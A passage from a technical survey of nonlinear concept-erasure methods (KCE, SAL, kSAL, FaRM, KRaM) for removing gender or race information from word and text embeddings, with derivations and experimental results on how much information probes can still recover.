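Both terms help determine the best outputs in the example. For a candidate output (a, b), the first term equals $(a^2 + b^2 - 1)^2 + 1$. It has its minimum value of 1 everywhere on the unit circle, including at about (0.71, 0.71), which lies on class 0's diagonal. The second term is $2a^2b^2$, which is zero only on the axes. Their sum is therefore smallest at four outputs, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

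Minimizing this loss exactly doesn't guarantee erasure, because the loss compares each output only with its own target, not with the outputs of the other class. If f sends all four points to (1, 0), the outputs contain no information about the class. If f instead sends class 0 to (1, 0) and class 1 to (0, 1), the loss is the same, but a linear probe can separate the classes perfectly.

For the GloVe words, f has two hidden layers of 512 and 300 units. It adds its output to the original vector, so it only has to learn what to change. The squared distance between the features of its outputs and the erased features averaged 1.81% of the erased features' squared length and ranged from 0.45% to 7.94%. Even a difference this small can be enough for a probe if it is consistent.

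### The protection doesn't transfer to other probes

Ravfogel and colleagues tested what they call the exhaustive RKHS hypothesis, the idea that for some kernel, erasing gender in its feature space prevents every nonlinear probe from predicting it. They used the gendered GloVe word vectors, scaled to unit length, and held back 4,500 of them for testing. Before erasure, probes using every kernel they tested predicted gender with at least 99% accuracy.

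They then trained new probes on the pre-images. Most were support vector machines, which are linear classifiers in a kernel's feature space, and these used the exact kernel rather than the 1,024 approximate features. The last probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The table shows each probe's accuracy at predicting gender, where guessing gives about 50%.

| Kernel used for erasure | Probe with the same kernel and settings | Linear probe | Polynomial probe, other settings | Gaussian probe, other settings | Neural network |
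|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 54% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 55% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 59% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 61% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 65% | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Equal mix of kernels | 49% | 58% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Learned mix of kernels | 69% | 57% | 98% | 96% | 97% |

The Laplace kernel resembles the Gaussian but uses the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, and the sigmoid kernel applies tanh to the inner product.

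KCE was partly effective against classifiers that used the same kernel as the erasure. The averages in the first column of results hide large differences between settings. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy in predicting gender was 49% at γ = 0.1, 68% at 0.15 and 89% at 0.2. With polynomial kernels, it ranged from 49% to 93% and was highest with degree 3 and the largest scaling factor. A linear probe on the projected features had scored at chance, so the leak must arise later, either because the approximate features miss part of the exact kernel or because the pre-image network restores some gender information. The experiments don't separate these two causes. Larger values of γ make a Gaussian kernel more sensitive to small differences between vectors, which probably makes both problems worse.

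KCE failed almost completely against other nonlinear probes. The neural network scored 97% regardless of which kernel was used for erasure. A polynomial-kernel probe scored 98% even after erasure with a polynomial kernel that had different settings. Nonlinear kernels protected against these probes no better than the linear kernel did. They also gave slightly less protection against a linear probe, which scored 55% to 65% after nonlinear erasure and 54% after linear erasure.

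Mixing the kernels didn't help. Ravfogel and colleagues rejected their hypothesis and concluded that protection against varied nonlinear probes remained an open problem. Other researchers have since reported lower leakage for KCE, but *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the problem as largely open, and Simai and colleagues write that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

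### What KCE costs, and a bias test it passes

Besides training a probe, one can detect gender in word vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It measures whether men's first names lie closer than women's to one set of words, such as scientific fields, and further from another, such as artistic fields. KCE reduced the test statistic for GloVe vectors from 1.56 to about 0.74 with science and art words, and from 1.69 to about 0.72 with career and family words.

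The linear kernel reduced both statistics as much as the nonlinear ones, so these associations seem to depend mainly on the linear part of the gender signal. A user who looked only at WEAT would conclude that all the kernels had removed a good deal of gender bias, even though a small neural network could still predict gender almost perfectly.

The word vectors kept nearly all their other content, but this is less impressive given that they also kept most of their gender information. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings for the word pairs in SimLex-999 was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 after it. Most words in a random sample also kept the same nearest neighbours, though "faith" dropped out of the top three for "spiritual".

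The researchers used the Gaussian kernel to erase gender from BERT vectors of biographies in Bias in Bios. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 76.93% to 74.19%. They did not report how well probes could still predict gender from these vectors, so it's hard to say how much gender information was removed for that 2.7-point drop. In a separate experiment on the same kind of data, LEACE lowered accuracy by 2.0 points and came with a proof of linear guardedness.

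### SAL: removing the directions that covary most

SAL comes from Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. It needs no classifier and no game. It computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XC}$ between the representation and the concept and takes its singular value decomposition:

$$\Sigma_{XC} = USV^\top.$$

The first columns of U and V are the unit vectors u and v for which $u^\top X$ and $v^\top C$ have the largest covariance. Each later pair does the same among directions perpendicular to the earlier ones, and the diagonal of S lists the covariances in descending order. SAL deletes the first k columns of U from the representation:

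$$Z = (I - U_kU_k^\top)\,X.$$

SAL removes the directions with large singular values and keeps the rest, the reverse of most uses of this decomposition. Once it has removed every direction with a nonzero singular value, no covariance with C remains, which is the condition for linear guardedness.

On the GloVe words, deleting one direction had no effect on a linear probe, and deleting two reduced its accuracy from 100% to 50.2%. By the theorem behind LEACE, deleting one direction should be enough for a two-valued concept. The second was probably needed because the experiment didn't centre the vectors. With one label column per gender, uncentred data give two directions, and the first can mostly reflect the average of all the vectors. Nonlinear probes could still predict gender even with 30 directions deleted.

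SAL is much faster than INLP, taking 0.35 seconds rather than 35 minutes to compute the projection for BERT vectors of the biographies. It also preserved more information about occupation. Accuracy in predicting occupation fell from 80% to 78% with SAL and to 69% with INLP. The gender gap in recognising occupations fell from 0.21 to 0.09 with SAL and to 0.06 with INLP.

SAL's advantage over INLP grew when few examples had concept labels. Shao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets but gave the erasure methods the "race" label for only 5,000 of them. In the most skewed version of the data, 80% of the positive tweets came from one group and 80% of the negative tweets from the other. The unmodified classifier had 72% accuracy, and its true positive rates for the two groups differed by 0.40. After SAL removed two directions, accuracy was 71% and the gap was 0.17. INLP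 reduced the gap to 0.08, but accuracy fell to 57%, which is close to guessing and leaves little room for a gap. INLP's accuracy also fell to 57% on balanced data, compared with 76% when it had all the concept labels. This may be because, with few examples, INLP's successive classifiers keep finding accidental patterns to remove.

These results all concern the linear method. They also required a new task classifier after erasure, because the original one performed poorly on the changed vectors. As a compromise for systems that cannot be retrained, Shao and colleagues tried a weighted average of the original and projected vectors. This preserves more task performance, but it is not strictly erasure, because an adversary who knows the map can invert it unless all the weight is on the projected vector.

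### kSAL: the same decomposition through Gram matrices

kSAL replaces X with its kernel features Φ(X), and C with features Ψ(C). The covariance matrix between them may be infinitely large, so kSAL finds its singular vectors indirectly. Let the columns of **Φ** and **Ψ** be the features of the n training examples and their labels, and let $\Omega = \mathbf{\Phi}\mathbf{\Psi}^\top$, which is the covariance up to a constant factor if the features have zero mean. The left singular vectors of Ω are the eigenvectors of $\Omega\Omega^\top$.

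The two Gram matrices, $K_X = \mathbf{\Phi}^\top\mathbf{\Phi}$ and $K_C = \mathbf{\Psi}^\top\mathbf{\Psi}$, are enough to find them. Suppose w is an eigenvector of the product $K_CK_X$ with eigenvalue λ. Then

$$\Omega\Omega^\top(\mathbf{\Phi}w) = \mathbf{\Phi}\mathbf{\Psi}^\top\mathbf{\Psi}\mathbf{\Phi}^\top\mathbf{\Phi}w = \mathbf{\Phi}K_CK_Xw = \lambda\,\mathbf{\Phi}w,$$

so **Φ**w is the direction that kSAL has to remove. The largest matrices in this calculation are n × n, however many features the kernel has.

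To delete the top k directions, kSAL factors the Gram matrix as $K_X = AA^\top$. The n rows of A are coordinates for the training examples, with the same inner products as their feature vectors. kSAL then computes a matrix L whose columns are an orthonormal basis for the subspace perpendicular to the k directions. The rows of AL are the erased representations.

These rows have n − k coordinates, so with 15,000 training examples and k = 2, each text becomes a vector of 14,998 numbers. kSAL avoids the pre-image problem by never returning to the original space, so any later model has to train on the new coordinates or directly on the reduced Gram matrix $ALL^\top A^\top$. A frozen model that takes BERT vectors as input can't use either.

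On the GloVe words, removing two directions reduced gender accuracy from 99.9% to 44.5% for the degree-2 polynomial kernel and from 95.7% to 50.2% for the Gaussian. On balanced classes, reversing the answers of a probe with 44.5% accuracy would give 55.5%, so a little signal may remain. More importantly, Shao and colleagues tested each kernel's erasure with the same kernel, the one test in which KCE also did fairly well.

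The results on whole texts were mixed. To limit computation, Shao and colleagues used 15,000 training examples, which still took about five hours on one processor. With the polynomial kernel, occupation accuracy stayed at 77% and the gender gap fell from 0.33 to 0.25. With the Gaussian kernel, accuracy rose from 61% to 68%, but the gap also rose, from 0.23 to 0.31. They suggest that removing directions pruned an overly rich feature space, and note that the Gaussian classifier overfitted heavily. On the balanced sentiment data, the gaps shrank by only 0.01 and 0.03.

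### Why one feature space is not enough

KCE and kSAL can only remove information that their kernel represents. Suppose class 0 is at (1, 0) and class 1 is at (−1, 0). The kernel $(x^\top x')^2$ gives both points the features (1, 0, 0), so a method that uses it removes nothing, and the sign of the first coordinate still reveals the class. In the four-cluster example, by contrast, the classes differed in the kernel features, but the linear method found no difference between them.

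A richer kernel doesn't solve the problem, because a probe can also be nonlinear in the erased features. With a Gaussian kernel, the four cluster centres have four linearly independent feature vectors. Removing the direction between the class means leaves one coordinate that is the same for all four points and two that are not. In those two coordinates, class 0 is now at (r, 0) and (−r, 0) and class 1 at (0, r) and (0, −r), where

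$$r = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-8\gamma}\right)}.$$

The class means are equal, so the result is linearly guarded. But it consists of the original four clusters, rescaled and rotated by 45 degrees, and a probe that compares the squares of the two coordinates recovers the class without error. In this example, the powerful kernel left the class recoverable in the new space, whereas the simple kernel erased it completely because it happened to merge points from different classes.

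This can happen even though the Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that two distributions with the same average feature vector must be identical. That property applies to the features Φ(Z) of actual vectors Z. KCE and kSAL instead equalise the average of the projected features PΦ(X) across classes, and in general no vector has those as its features. Z would have the same distribution in every class if the pre-image network produced vectors whose average features Φ(Z) were the same in every class, but its loss doesn't enforce this. Akbari and colleagues make the same criticism of both methods, and their own method instead minimises a kernel measure of dependence between C and the output itself.

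### What approximately Gaussian features would add

There is one important case in which zero covariance is enough. If two variables are jointly Gaussian and have zero covariance, they are independent. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, build a kernel method on this fact. Each of the r coordinates of their erased representation is a weighted sum of kernel values, $Z_j = \sum_i \theta_{ji}\,\kappa(x_i, X)$, and they measure dependence as

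$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z, C) = \sum_{j=1}^{r}\sum_{\beta}\mathrm{Cov}^2\left(Z_j,\ \beta(C)\right),$$

where β runs over a basis of functions of the concept. The measure transforms C in every possible way but leaves Z as it is. Transforming Z as well would detect all dependence, but it would also put one kernel inside another, and the problem would lose its closed-form solution. As it stands, an eigenvalue calculation finds the weights that best trade dependence on the task label Y against dependence on C.

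The Gaussian assumption comes from a classical result that low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look normal. Here Z is a projection of n kernel values to r coordinates, with n large and r small. In experiments on synthetic data, census records and photographs of faces, Sadeghi and colleagues found that their measure fell nearly together with the actual dependence. If the assumption fails, a measure of zero guarantees only mean independence, $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid C] = \mathbb{E}[Z]$.

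For a categorical concept, mean independence is equivalent to linear guardedness, so without the Gaussian assumption the measure guarantees no more than LEACE does. Even when each class is Gaussian, the classes must have the same covariance matrix. If both classes have mean zero but one is twice as spread out as the other, a probe can use a vector's length to guess the class better.

The argument also applies poorly to KCE and kSAL because it concerns projections onto a few dimensions, whereas KCE keeps all but one of its 1,024 features and kSAL keeps n − k. Akbari and colleagues point out that the two methods would guarantee independence only if the kernel's features were approximately Gaussian, which neither method ensures.

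Another gap in kSAL is that its experiments use a plain inner product as the kernel for C, which can lose a lot of information when C is numerical. It loses nothing when C is categorical, because any function of a category is a weighted sum of its indicator columns. Sadeghi and colleagues, for example, build a synthetic dataset by drawing u from a standard normal distribution, then setting one coordinate of X to cos(πu/6) plus slight noise and one coordinate of C to sin(πu/6). The cosine almost determines the size of the sine but not its sign, so the average of C is zero whatever X is. No function of X therefore covaries with C, and kSAL with a plain inner product would remove nothing, although X reveals $C^2$ almost exactly. A nonlinear kernel for C would fix this.

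### When the later model uses the same kernel

A guarantee in one RKHS is more useful if the person erasing the concept also chooses the model that will use the result. A kernel regression with the same kernel is linear in that kernel's features, so it belongs to the class of probes that the erasure targets. *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods* (Störck, Hinder and Hammer, 2025) uses this setting to extend INLP to kernels and to numerical concepts such as age.

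Each round fits a ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the concept values c from the kernel features. It then projects out the direction the regression used. In terms of the Gram matrix, one round is

$$K' = K - \frac{Kb\,b^\top K}{b^\top Kb}, \qquad b = (K + \tilde\alpha I)^{-1}c,$$

where $\tilde\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The output is a new Gram matrix, which any kernel method can use in place of the old one.

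In one experiment, the researchers predicted the incomes of people in Montana, with age as the concept to erase. They compared their method with linear projections of the original data, training the same kind of kernel regression after each. Linear erasure made the predictions fairer at first, but after a certain point further rounds, up to 200 in total, only increased the prediction error. The kernel method also lost accuracy, but it kept reducing how much the predictions depended on age. Its advantage was much clearer on two of the fairness measures than on the third.

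The method takes about $n^3$ operations per round and stores about $n^2$ numbers. A Nyström approximation of the matrix inverse saved time and gave similar results, but the full Gram matrix still had to fit in memory. Störck and colleagues measured the fairness of the final predictions but did not test how well other probes could recover age. Anyone who has the new Gram matrix can factor it into coordinates for each person and train a neural network on them to try to recover age, so the protection depends on releasing only the predictions.

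## FaRM: maximising the coding rate within each concept class

KCE and kSAL delete directions that separate the concept classes. Fairness-aware Rate Maximization (FaRM), by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, trains a neural network to spread out the vectors within each class, in the hope that the classes will overlap and no probe can tell them apart. It measures spread by the coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits per vector needed to store a set of vectors to within a fixed error.

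### The coding rate as a volume

In *Segmentation of Multivariate Mixed Data via Lossy Data Coding and Compression*, Ma, Derksen and colleagues (2006) used the coding rate to sort mixed data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into groups. They looked for the grouping that let them store the data in the fewest bits.

Take n vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$ with d coordinates each, and allow storage to shift each vector by an average squared distance of ε². Write M for their second-moment matrix,

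$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top.$$

The allowed error surrounds each vector with a small ball of noise. The noisy vectors together fill a region whose volume is proportional to the square root of $\det(\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{d}I + M)$, while the volume of one ball is proportional to the square root of $\det(\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{d}I)$. Dividing the first volume by the second gives the number of balls that fit into the region. The base-2 logarithm of that number is how many bits it takes to say which ball a vector is in:

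$$R(Z) = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{d}{\epsilon^2}M\right).$$

For vectors from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, this formula is close to the theoretical minimum if the error is small compared with the spread in every direction. For larger errors, it is an upper bound on that minimum. Learned representations are rarely Gaussian, so for them R(Z) mainly measures volume, which grows as the vectors spread over more directions.

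If the vectors fall into classes, one can also compute the rate of each class separately and average the results. With $n_j$ vectors in class j and $M_j$ for the second-moment matrix of that class,

$$R^c(Z) = \sum_{j}\frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{d}{\epsilon^2}M_j\right).$$

In *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020) introduced maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²), which trains classifiers by making the difference between the two rates, R − R^c, as large as possible. This makes each class compact while keeping the whole set spread out. They prove that, given enough dimensions and a small enough ε, the best solution puts the classes in subspaces at right angles to each other. On the image dataset CIFAR10, with half the training labels corrupted, MCR² reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the usual cross-entropy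 loss. According to *A Local Geometric Analysis of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction via Error Bounds* (2026), researchers have since applied MCR² to image segmentation and to generating images and text.

FaRM reverses the aim by maximising R^c, the coding rate within the classes. In a small example with d = 2, n = 4 and ε = 1, both vectors of one class are at (1, 0) and both vectors of the other are at (0, 1). Then $M = \tfrac{1}{2}I$, so R = ½ log₂ 4 = 1. Each class lies along a single axis, so R^c = ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79. If each class instead has one vector at each point, the full set of vectors is unchanged and R is still 1, but each class now covers both axes and R^c rises to 1. The classes then contain identical vectors, so no probe can separate them.

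### Two objectives, with opposite signs for R

Without task labels, FaRM trains its network to maximise

$$R^c(Z) + R(Z).$$

With task labels Y, it trains the network together with a task classifier and maximises

$$-\mathrm{CE}(\hat{Y}, Y) + \lambda\left[R^c(Z) - R(Z)\right],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss of the classifier's predictions $\hat{Y}$, and λ sets the weight of erasure.

Both versions reward a large R^c, which spreads out the vectors within each class. In the unsupervised version, R serves as a proxy for utility, because a large total rate prevents the network from collapsing all the vectors into a few directions. The supervised version doesn't need this protection, because a collapsed representation would ruin the task classifier. It subtracts R to draw the classes together, since with a large R the whole set of vectors could expand while the classes stayed separate.

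The unsupervised objective also equals 2R − (R − R^c). Both versions therefore penalise the quantity that MCR² maximises, but only the unsupervised one also rewards total spread. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tested the objective without that reward by maximising only R^c − R on the GloVe words. A probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell to 49.8%, but the rank of the matrix of erased vectors also fell from 300 to 2, so almost all other information was lost too. Mapping every word to the same vector would have achieved the best possible score, because R and R^c would then be equal.

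The vectors also need a fixed length. Multiplying all four vectors in the small example by 10 raises R from 1 to about 6.7 without changing what a probe can learn from them, so an unrestricted network could improve its score by enlarging its output. FaRM prevents this with layer normalisation, which gives every vector the same length. But in the published algorithm, the normalisation applies only inside the loss, and the final vectors are the network's unnormalised output. If the code follows that description, the lengths of the final vectors could carry information about C that the loss doesn't measure.

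### What the best possible score guarantees

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi don't prove that FaRM guards a concept, and a short derivation shows that its loss can't supply such a proof. The overall matrix M is the average of the class matrices $M_j$, weighted by class size. The log-determinant is strictly concave, so its value at an average of different matrices is higher than the average of its values. Therefore

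$$R^c(Z) \le R(Z), \quad\text{with equality exactly when } M_1 = M_2 = \dots = M_k.$$

Yu and colleagues prove this inequality for MCR², which moves the vectors as far from equality as possible. In FaRM, it means the supervised penalty is zero whenever all classes have the same second-moment matrix.

The unsupervised objective leads to the same condition. For vectors of length 1, R is at most $\tfrac{d}{2}\log_2(1 + 1/\epsilon^2)$, which it reaches when $M = I/d$, meaning that the vectors spread evenly over all directions. The objective R^c + R is therefore at most twice this bound, and it reaches that maximum exactly when every class has $M_j = I/d$. In the small example the maximum is 2, which the mixed arrangement reaches.

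The rates also reach their maximum when one class lies at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other at (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Flipping the sign of a vector z doesn't change $zz^\top$, so both classes have $M_j = \tfrac{1}{2}I$ and both rates equal 1. But the two coordinates add up to 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, so a linear probe can separate the classes without error. A perfect score on FaRM's loss therefore doesn't guarantee even linear guardedness.

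Equal second moments mean that the product of any two coordinates has the same average in every class. By the theorem behind LEACE, this is linear guardedness in the features of the kernel $(x^\top x')^2$, which are identical for (1, 0) and (−1, 0). FaRM and LEACE therefore have complementary weaknesses. LEACE compares class means, so it leaves the four-cluster example unchanged. Scaling those clusters to unit length gives an R of 1 and an R^c of 0.79, so FaRM's loss reflects the difference between the classes.

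The sign problem comes from measuring spread around the origin instead of around each class's own mean. Ma and colleagues give a separate formula for data whose mean isn't zero. It uses the covariance matrix and adds the bits needed to store the mean once, which become negligible per vector in a large class. With covariances in place of second moments, each class in the sign-flip example would have a rate of 0.5, compared with 1 for the whole set, and the loss would reflect the difference. It would still miss other differences between classes. For example, if one class consists of the points (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) and the other is the same square rotated by 45 degrees, the two have the same mean and covariance, but a nonlinear probe can easily tell them apart.

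A later method by the same researchers would avoid this limit in principle. In *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (2023), a second network is trained to transform the representation so that R − R^c for the concept is as large as possible, while the encoder is trained to make it small. If no transformation could make the classes' second moments differ, the representation would be independent of the concept. But training covers only some transformations, so the second network can miss a leak, as the adversary in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments did.

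Whether FaRM erases a concept therefore depends on which solution its training finds. Suppose two classes have means m + g and m − g and the same covariance. Their second-moment matrices differ by $2(mg^\top + gm^\top)$. The network can remove this difference by shrinking g, which hides the concept because g separates the classes, or by shrinking their shared offset m, which does not hide it.

Utility isn't guaranteed either, because neither rate compares Z with X. Swapping the outputs for two words of the same class leaves R and R^c unchanged, so a network that scrambled the whole vocabulary within each class would score as well as one that kept every word close to its old neighbours. In the unsupervised version, what information survives depends on how smoothly the network maps similar inputs to similar outputs.

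### Word vectors: less gender, and less of everything else

FaRM hid gender in GloVe embeddings far better than INLP's linear projection did. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used a four-layer network for FaRM. A neural-network probe trained on its output predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy, compared with 86.3% after INLP.

They also report that the erased vectors had rank 247, compared with 210 after INLP, and take this as evidence that FaRM preserves more information. Rank is weak evidence, though, since random vectors have the full rank of 300. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods, they found that FaRM's vectors kept 65% of their nearest neighbours on average, while INLP's kept 85%. Random vectors would keep about 50%, so by this measure FaRM lost much more of the original structure than INLP did.

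Other tests also show a substantial loss, although the vectors remained useful:

| Test on the GloVe words | Before | After FaRM |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human similarity ratings, SimLex-999 | 0.374 | 0.242 |
| Correlation with human similarity ratings, WordSim-353 | 0.695 | 0.503 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, F1 score | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews, accuracy | 80.9% | 74.6% |

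Some distortion is unavoidable, because a Gaussian kernel depends only on the distances between vectors, and a map that preserved every distance would leave a Gaussian-kernel probe as accurate as before. But this doesn't show how much distortion gender erasure requires, and FaRM has no term to minimise it.

Erasure did the most harm on the biographies, where the researchers again used a four-layer network. They tested BERT vectors and FastText vectors, which are sums of the vectors for a text's individual words. Always guessing the majority class gives 53.9% accuracy for gender and about 29% for occupation.

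| Vectors | Method | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 99.6% | 80.9% |
| BERT | INLP | 94.9% | 77.8% |
| BERT | FaRM | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| FastText | None | 98.9% | 79.9% |
| FastText | INLP | 67.4% | 76.3% |
| FastText | FaRM | 57.6% | 54.8% |

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi attribute the loss to the correlation between gender and occupation. That correlation does force some loss, but probably not all of it, because the objective does little to preserve X. They also found that a shallower network or shorter training kept occupation accuracy high but left a lot of gender information in place. Network depth therefore in effect controls the trade-off, and they had no principled way to choose it. Four layers were enough for GloVe and the biographies, while the tweets needed seven. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* points out that these networks also have many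 more trainable parameters than a projection.

### Tweets with a growing correlation

The DIAL tweets allow a more controlled test, using skewed versions of the dataset like those Shao and colleagues used for SAL. For example, when 80% of the happy tweets are in African-American English, 20% of the sad ones are. The vectors came from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, and the erasure methods did not use the sentiment labels. Before erasure, a probe predicted "race" with 87% to 88% accuracy in every version.

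| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | "Race" accuracy, INLP | "Race" accuracy, FaRM | Sentiment accuracy, INLP | Sentiment accuracy, FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.5% | 54.2% | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| 60% | 82.2% | 69.9% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 69.0% | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| 80% | 69.9% | 52.1% | 64.5% | 63.5% |

Compared with INLP, FaRM leaked 11 to 18 points less and lost a similar amount of sentiment accuracy. That loss grew with the correlation, as one would expect, but the leakage followed no such pattern. It was close to chance in the 50% and 80% versions but near 70% in the two between them, so the same method with the same kind of network did not erase "race" reliably.

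Even the low figures may understate the leakage. The researchers also report demographic parity (DP), which adds up, over all task labels, the difference between the two groups in how often the classifier predicts that label. If the groups are equally large, someone who sees only the classifier's prediction can guess the group with an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{DP}}{4},$$

by always choosing the group that receives that prediction more often. After FaRM, DP in the 80% version was 0.22, which gives 55.5%. The neural-network probe reached only 52.1%, although it had the whole vector to work with.

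### With task labels: FaRM and adversarial scrubbing

For the supervised version, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi fine-tuned BERT itself and used a small network as the task classifier. They set λ to 0.01, though values from 0.0001 to 1 gave similar results. They compared FaRM with ordinary fine-tuning and with adversarial scrubbing (AdS), an earlier method that trains the encoder to defeat a probe. Besides DIAL and the biographies, they used PAN16, a set of tweets labelled with the author's age and gender, where the task is again to detect mentions of other users.

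Leakage in this table is the probe's F1 score for the concept minus the score for always guessing the majority class, in points. F1 combines precision and recall.

| Data and task | Concept | Task F1, AdS | Task F1, FaRM | Leakage, fine-tuning only | Leakage, AdS | Leakage, FaRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL, sentiment | "Race" | 72.9 | 73.2 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| DIAL, mention | "Race" | 81.1 | 78.8 | 28.7 | 21.7 | 0.3 |
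| PAN16, mention | Gender | 89.7 | 88.7 | 15.1 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| PAN16, mention | Age | 89.2 | 88.6 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Biographies, occupation | Gender | 99.9 | 99.9 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 7.4 |

On the tweets, FaRM reduced measured leakage almost to zero and lost at most 2.3 points of task performance relative to AdS. On DIAL sentiment, however, the probe must have missed some leakage, because the task classifier's DP was 0.26 after FaRM, only slightly better than the 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning. If the groups are of equal size, a DP of 0.26 makes it possible to guess "race" from the predicted sentiment alone with 56.5% accuracy.

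On the biographies, FaRM leaked more than AdS and only slightly less than ordinary fine-tuning. Some leakage is inevitable, because all three models identified the occupation almost perfectly and occupation is correlated with gender. AdS's advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Its DP was 0.45 and FaRM's was 0.42, so guessing gender from the predicted occupations alone would work about equally well for both, with roughly 61% accuracy in groups of equal size. Another reported measure, the length of the shortest code for the gender labels given the vectors, slightly favours FaRM.

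Akbari and colleagues later found much more leakage with the strongest of their nonlinear probes. They tested existing methods, including FaRM and AdS, on fine-tuned BERT. Even after the best of these methods, the probe still predicted the concept with accuracy 12 points above chance on DIAL mention, 13 on DIAL sentiment and 14 on the biographies. When they applied FaRM to GPT-2 vectors of the biographies, accuracy at predicting occupation fell almost to chance. These results fit FaRM's objective, under which both erasure and utility depend on how training goes.

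### Removing two attributes at once

FaRM needs a concept that divides the data into classes, a restriction that KRaM later removed, but it can handle several such concepts together. With age and gender, for instance, one version adds a separate penalty R^c − R for each concept. Another uses a single penalty and counts each item as half a member of its age class and half a member of its gender class. The penalties in both versions are zero when all the age and gender classes have the same second-moment matrix.

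Hiding age and gender separately doesn't necessarily hide their combination. A probe might be unable to predict either one and still recognise that an author is either a young woman or an older man. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi therefore also trained a probe to predict the combined group on PAN16. AdS left 2.2 points of leakage for age and 1.6 for gender, but 9.1 for the combination. Both versions of FaRM reduced leakage to zero for age and gender. The version with separate penalties left 0.7 points for the combination and lowered F1 on the mention task from 88.6 to 87.0. The version with a single penalty left no leakage for the combination and lowered F1 to 86.4.

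Neither penalty requires the combined groups to match, so this good result also came from training, not from the loss. With separate penalties, the classifier became less fair in one respect, as the gap between women and men in how often it classified tweets correctly rose from 0.014 to 0.025.

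## KRaM: a coding rate weighted by similarity of concept labels

FaRM computes one coding rate per class, so it has to divide a concept such as age or income into bins before erasing it. The Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximizer (KRaM), which Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the classes with a kernel that measures how similar two concept labels are. KRaM can therefore erase concepts whose labels are numbers or vectors as well as categories. KCE also uses a kernel, but to compare representations rather than labels.

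### One formula for every type of concept

Let the n erased representations be the rows of a matrix Z. The coding rate depends only on their inner products, because

$$R(Z) = \tfrac12\log_2\det(I + s\,ZZ^\top), \qquad s = \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2},$$

has the same value as the earlier formula with the second-moment matrix. KRaM multiplies each inner product by the similarity $K_{ij} = \kappa(c_i, c_j)$ of the two items' labels:

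$$R(Z \mid K) = \tfrac12\log_2\det\bigl(I + s\,(K \odot ZZ^\top)\bigr).$$

The symbol ⊙ means entrywise multiplication. For a categorical concept, $K_{ij}$ is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. For a numerical or vector-valued concept, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel. R(Z|K) is large only when items with similar labels have vectors pointing in different directions, and pairs with very different labels have little effect on it. As in FaRM, layer normalisation fixes the length of the vectors.

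With a categorical concept, the zeros in K split the matrix into one block per class. The determinant is then the product of the blocks' determinants, so

$$R(Z \mid K) = \sum_j \frac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{n_j}{n}\cdot\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}M_j\right),$$

where $M_j$ is again the second-moment matrix of class j. FaRM's R^c differs only in having the class's share $n_j/n$ in front of the logarithm instead of inside it. But R^c is never larger than R(Z), whereas R(Z|K) is never smaller.

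One can think of R(Z|K) as roughly the number of bits needed to store a vector together with its label. Let ψ(c) be the kernel's features for a label c. Then $K_{ij}$ times the inner product of $z_i$ and $z_j$ is the inner product of two longer vectors, whose entries are the products of each coordinate of z with each feature in ψ(c). R(Z|K) measures the volume of these joint vectors. The difference R(Z|K) − R(Z) then roughly measures how uncertain the label remains once the vector is known, so an eraser should make it large.

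The four vectors from the FaRM example, with d = 2, n = 4 and ε = 1, show the effect. If both vectors of one class are at (1, 0) and both of the other are at (0, 1), each block contributes ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5, so R(Z|K) is 1, the same as R(Z). If each class has one vector at each point, each block contributes ½ log₂ 2.25, so R(Z|K) rises to about 1.17 while R(Z) stays at 1.

### What Lemma 1 bounds

For vectors of length 1 and a kernel with κ(c, c) = 1, Lemma 1 of the KRaM paper states that

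$$R(Z) \le R(Z \mid K) \le U, \qquad U = \frac{n}{2}\log_2(1 + s).$$

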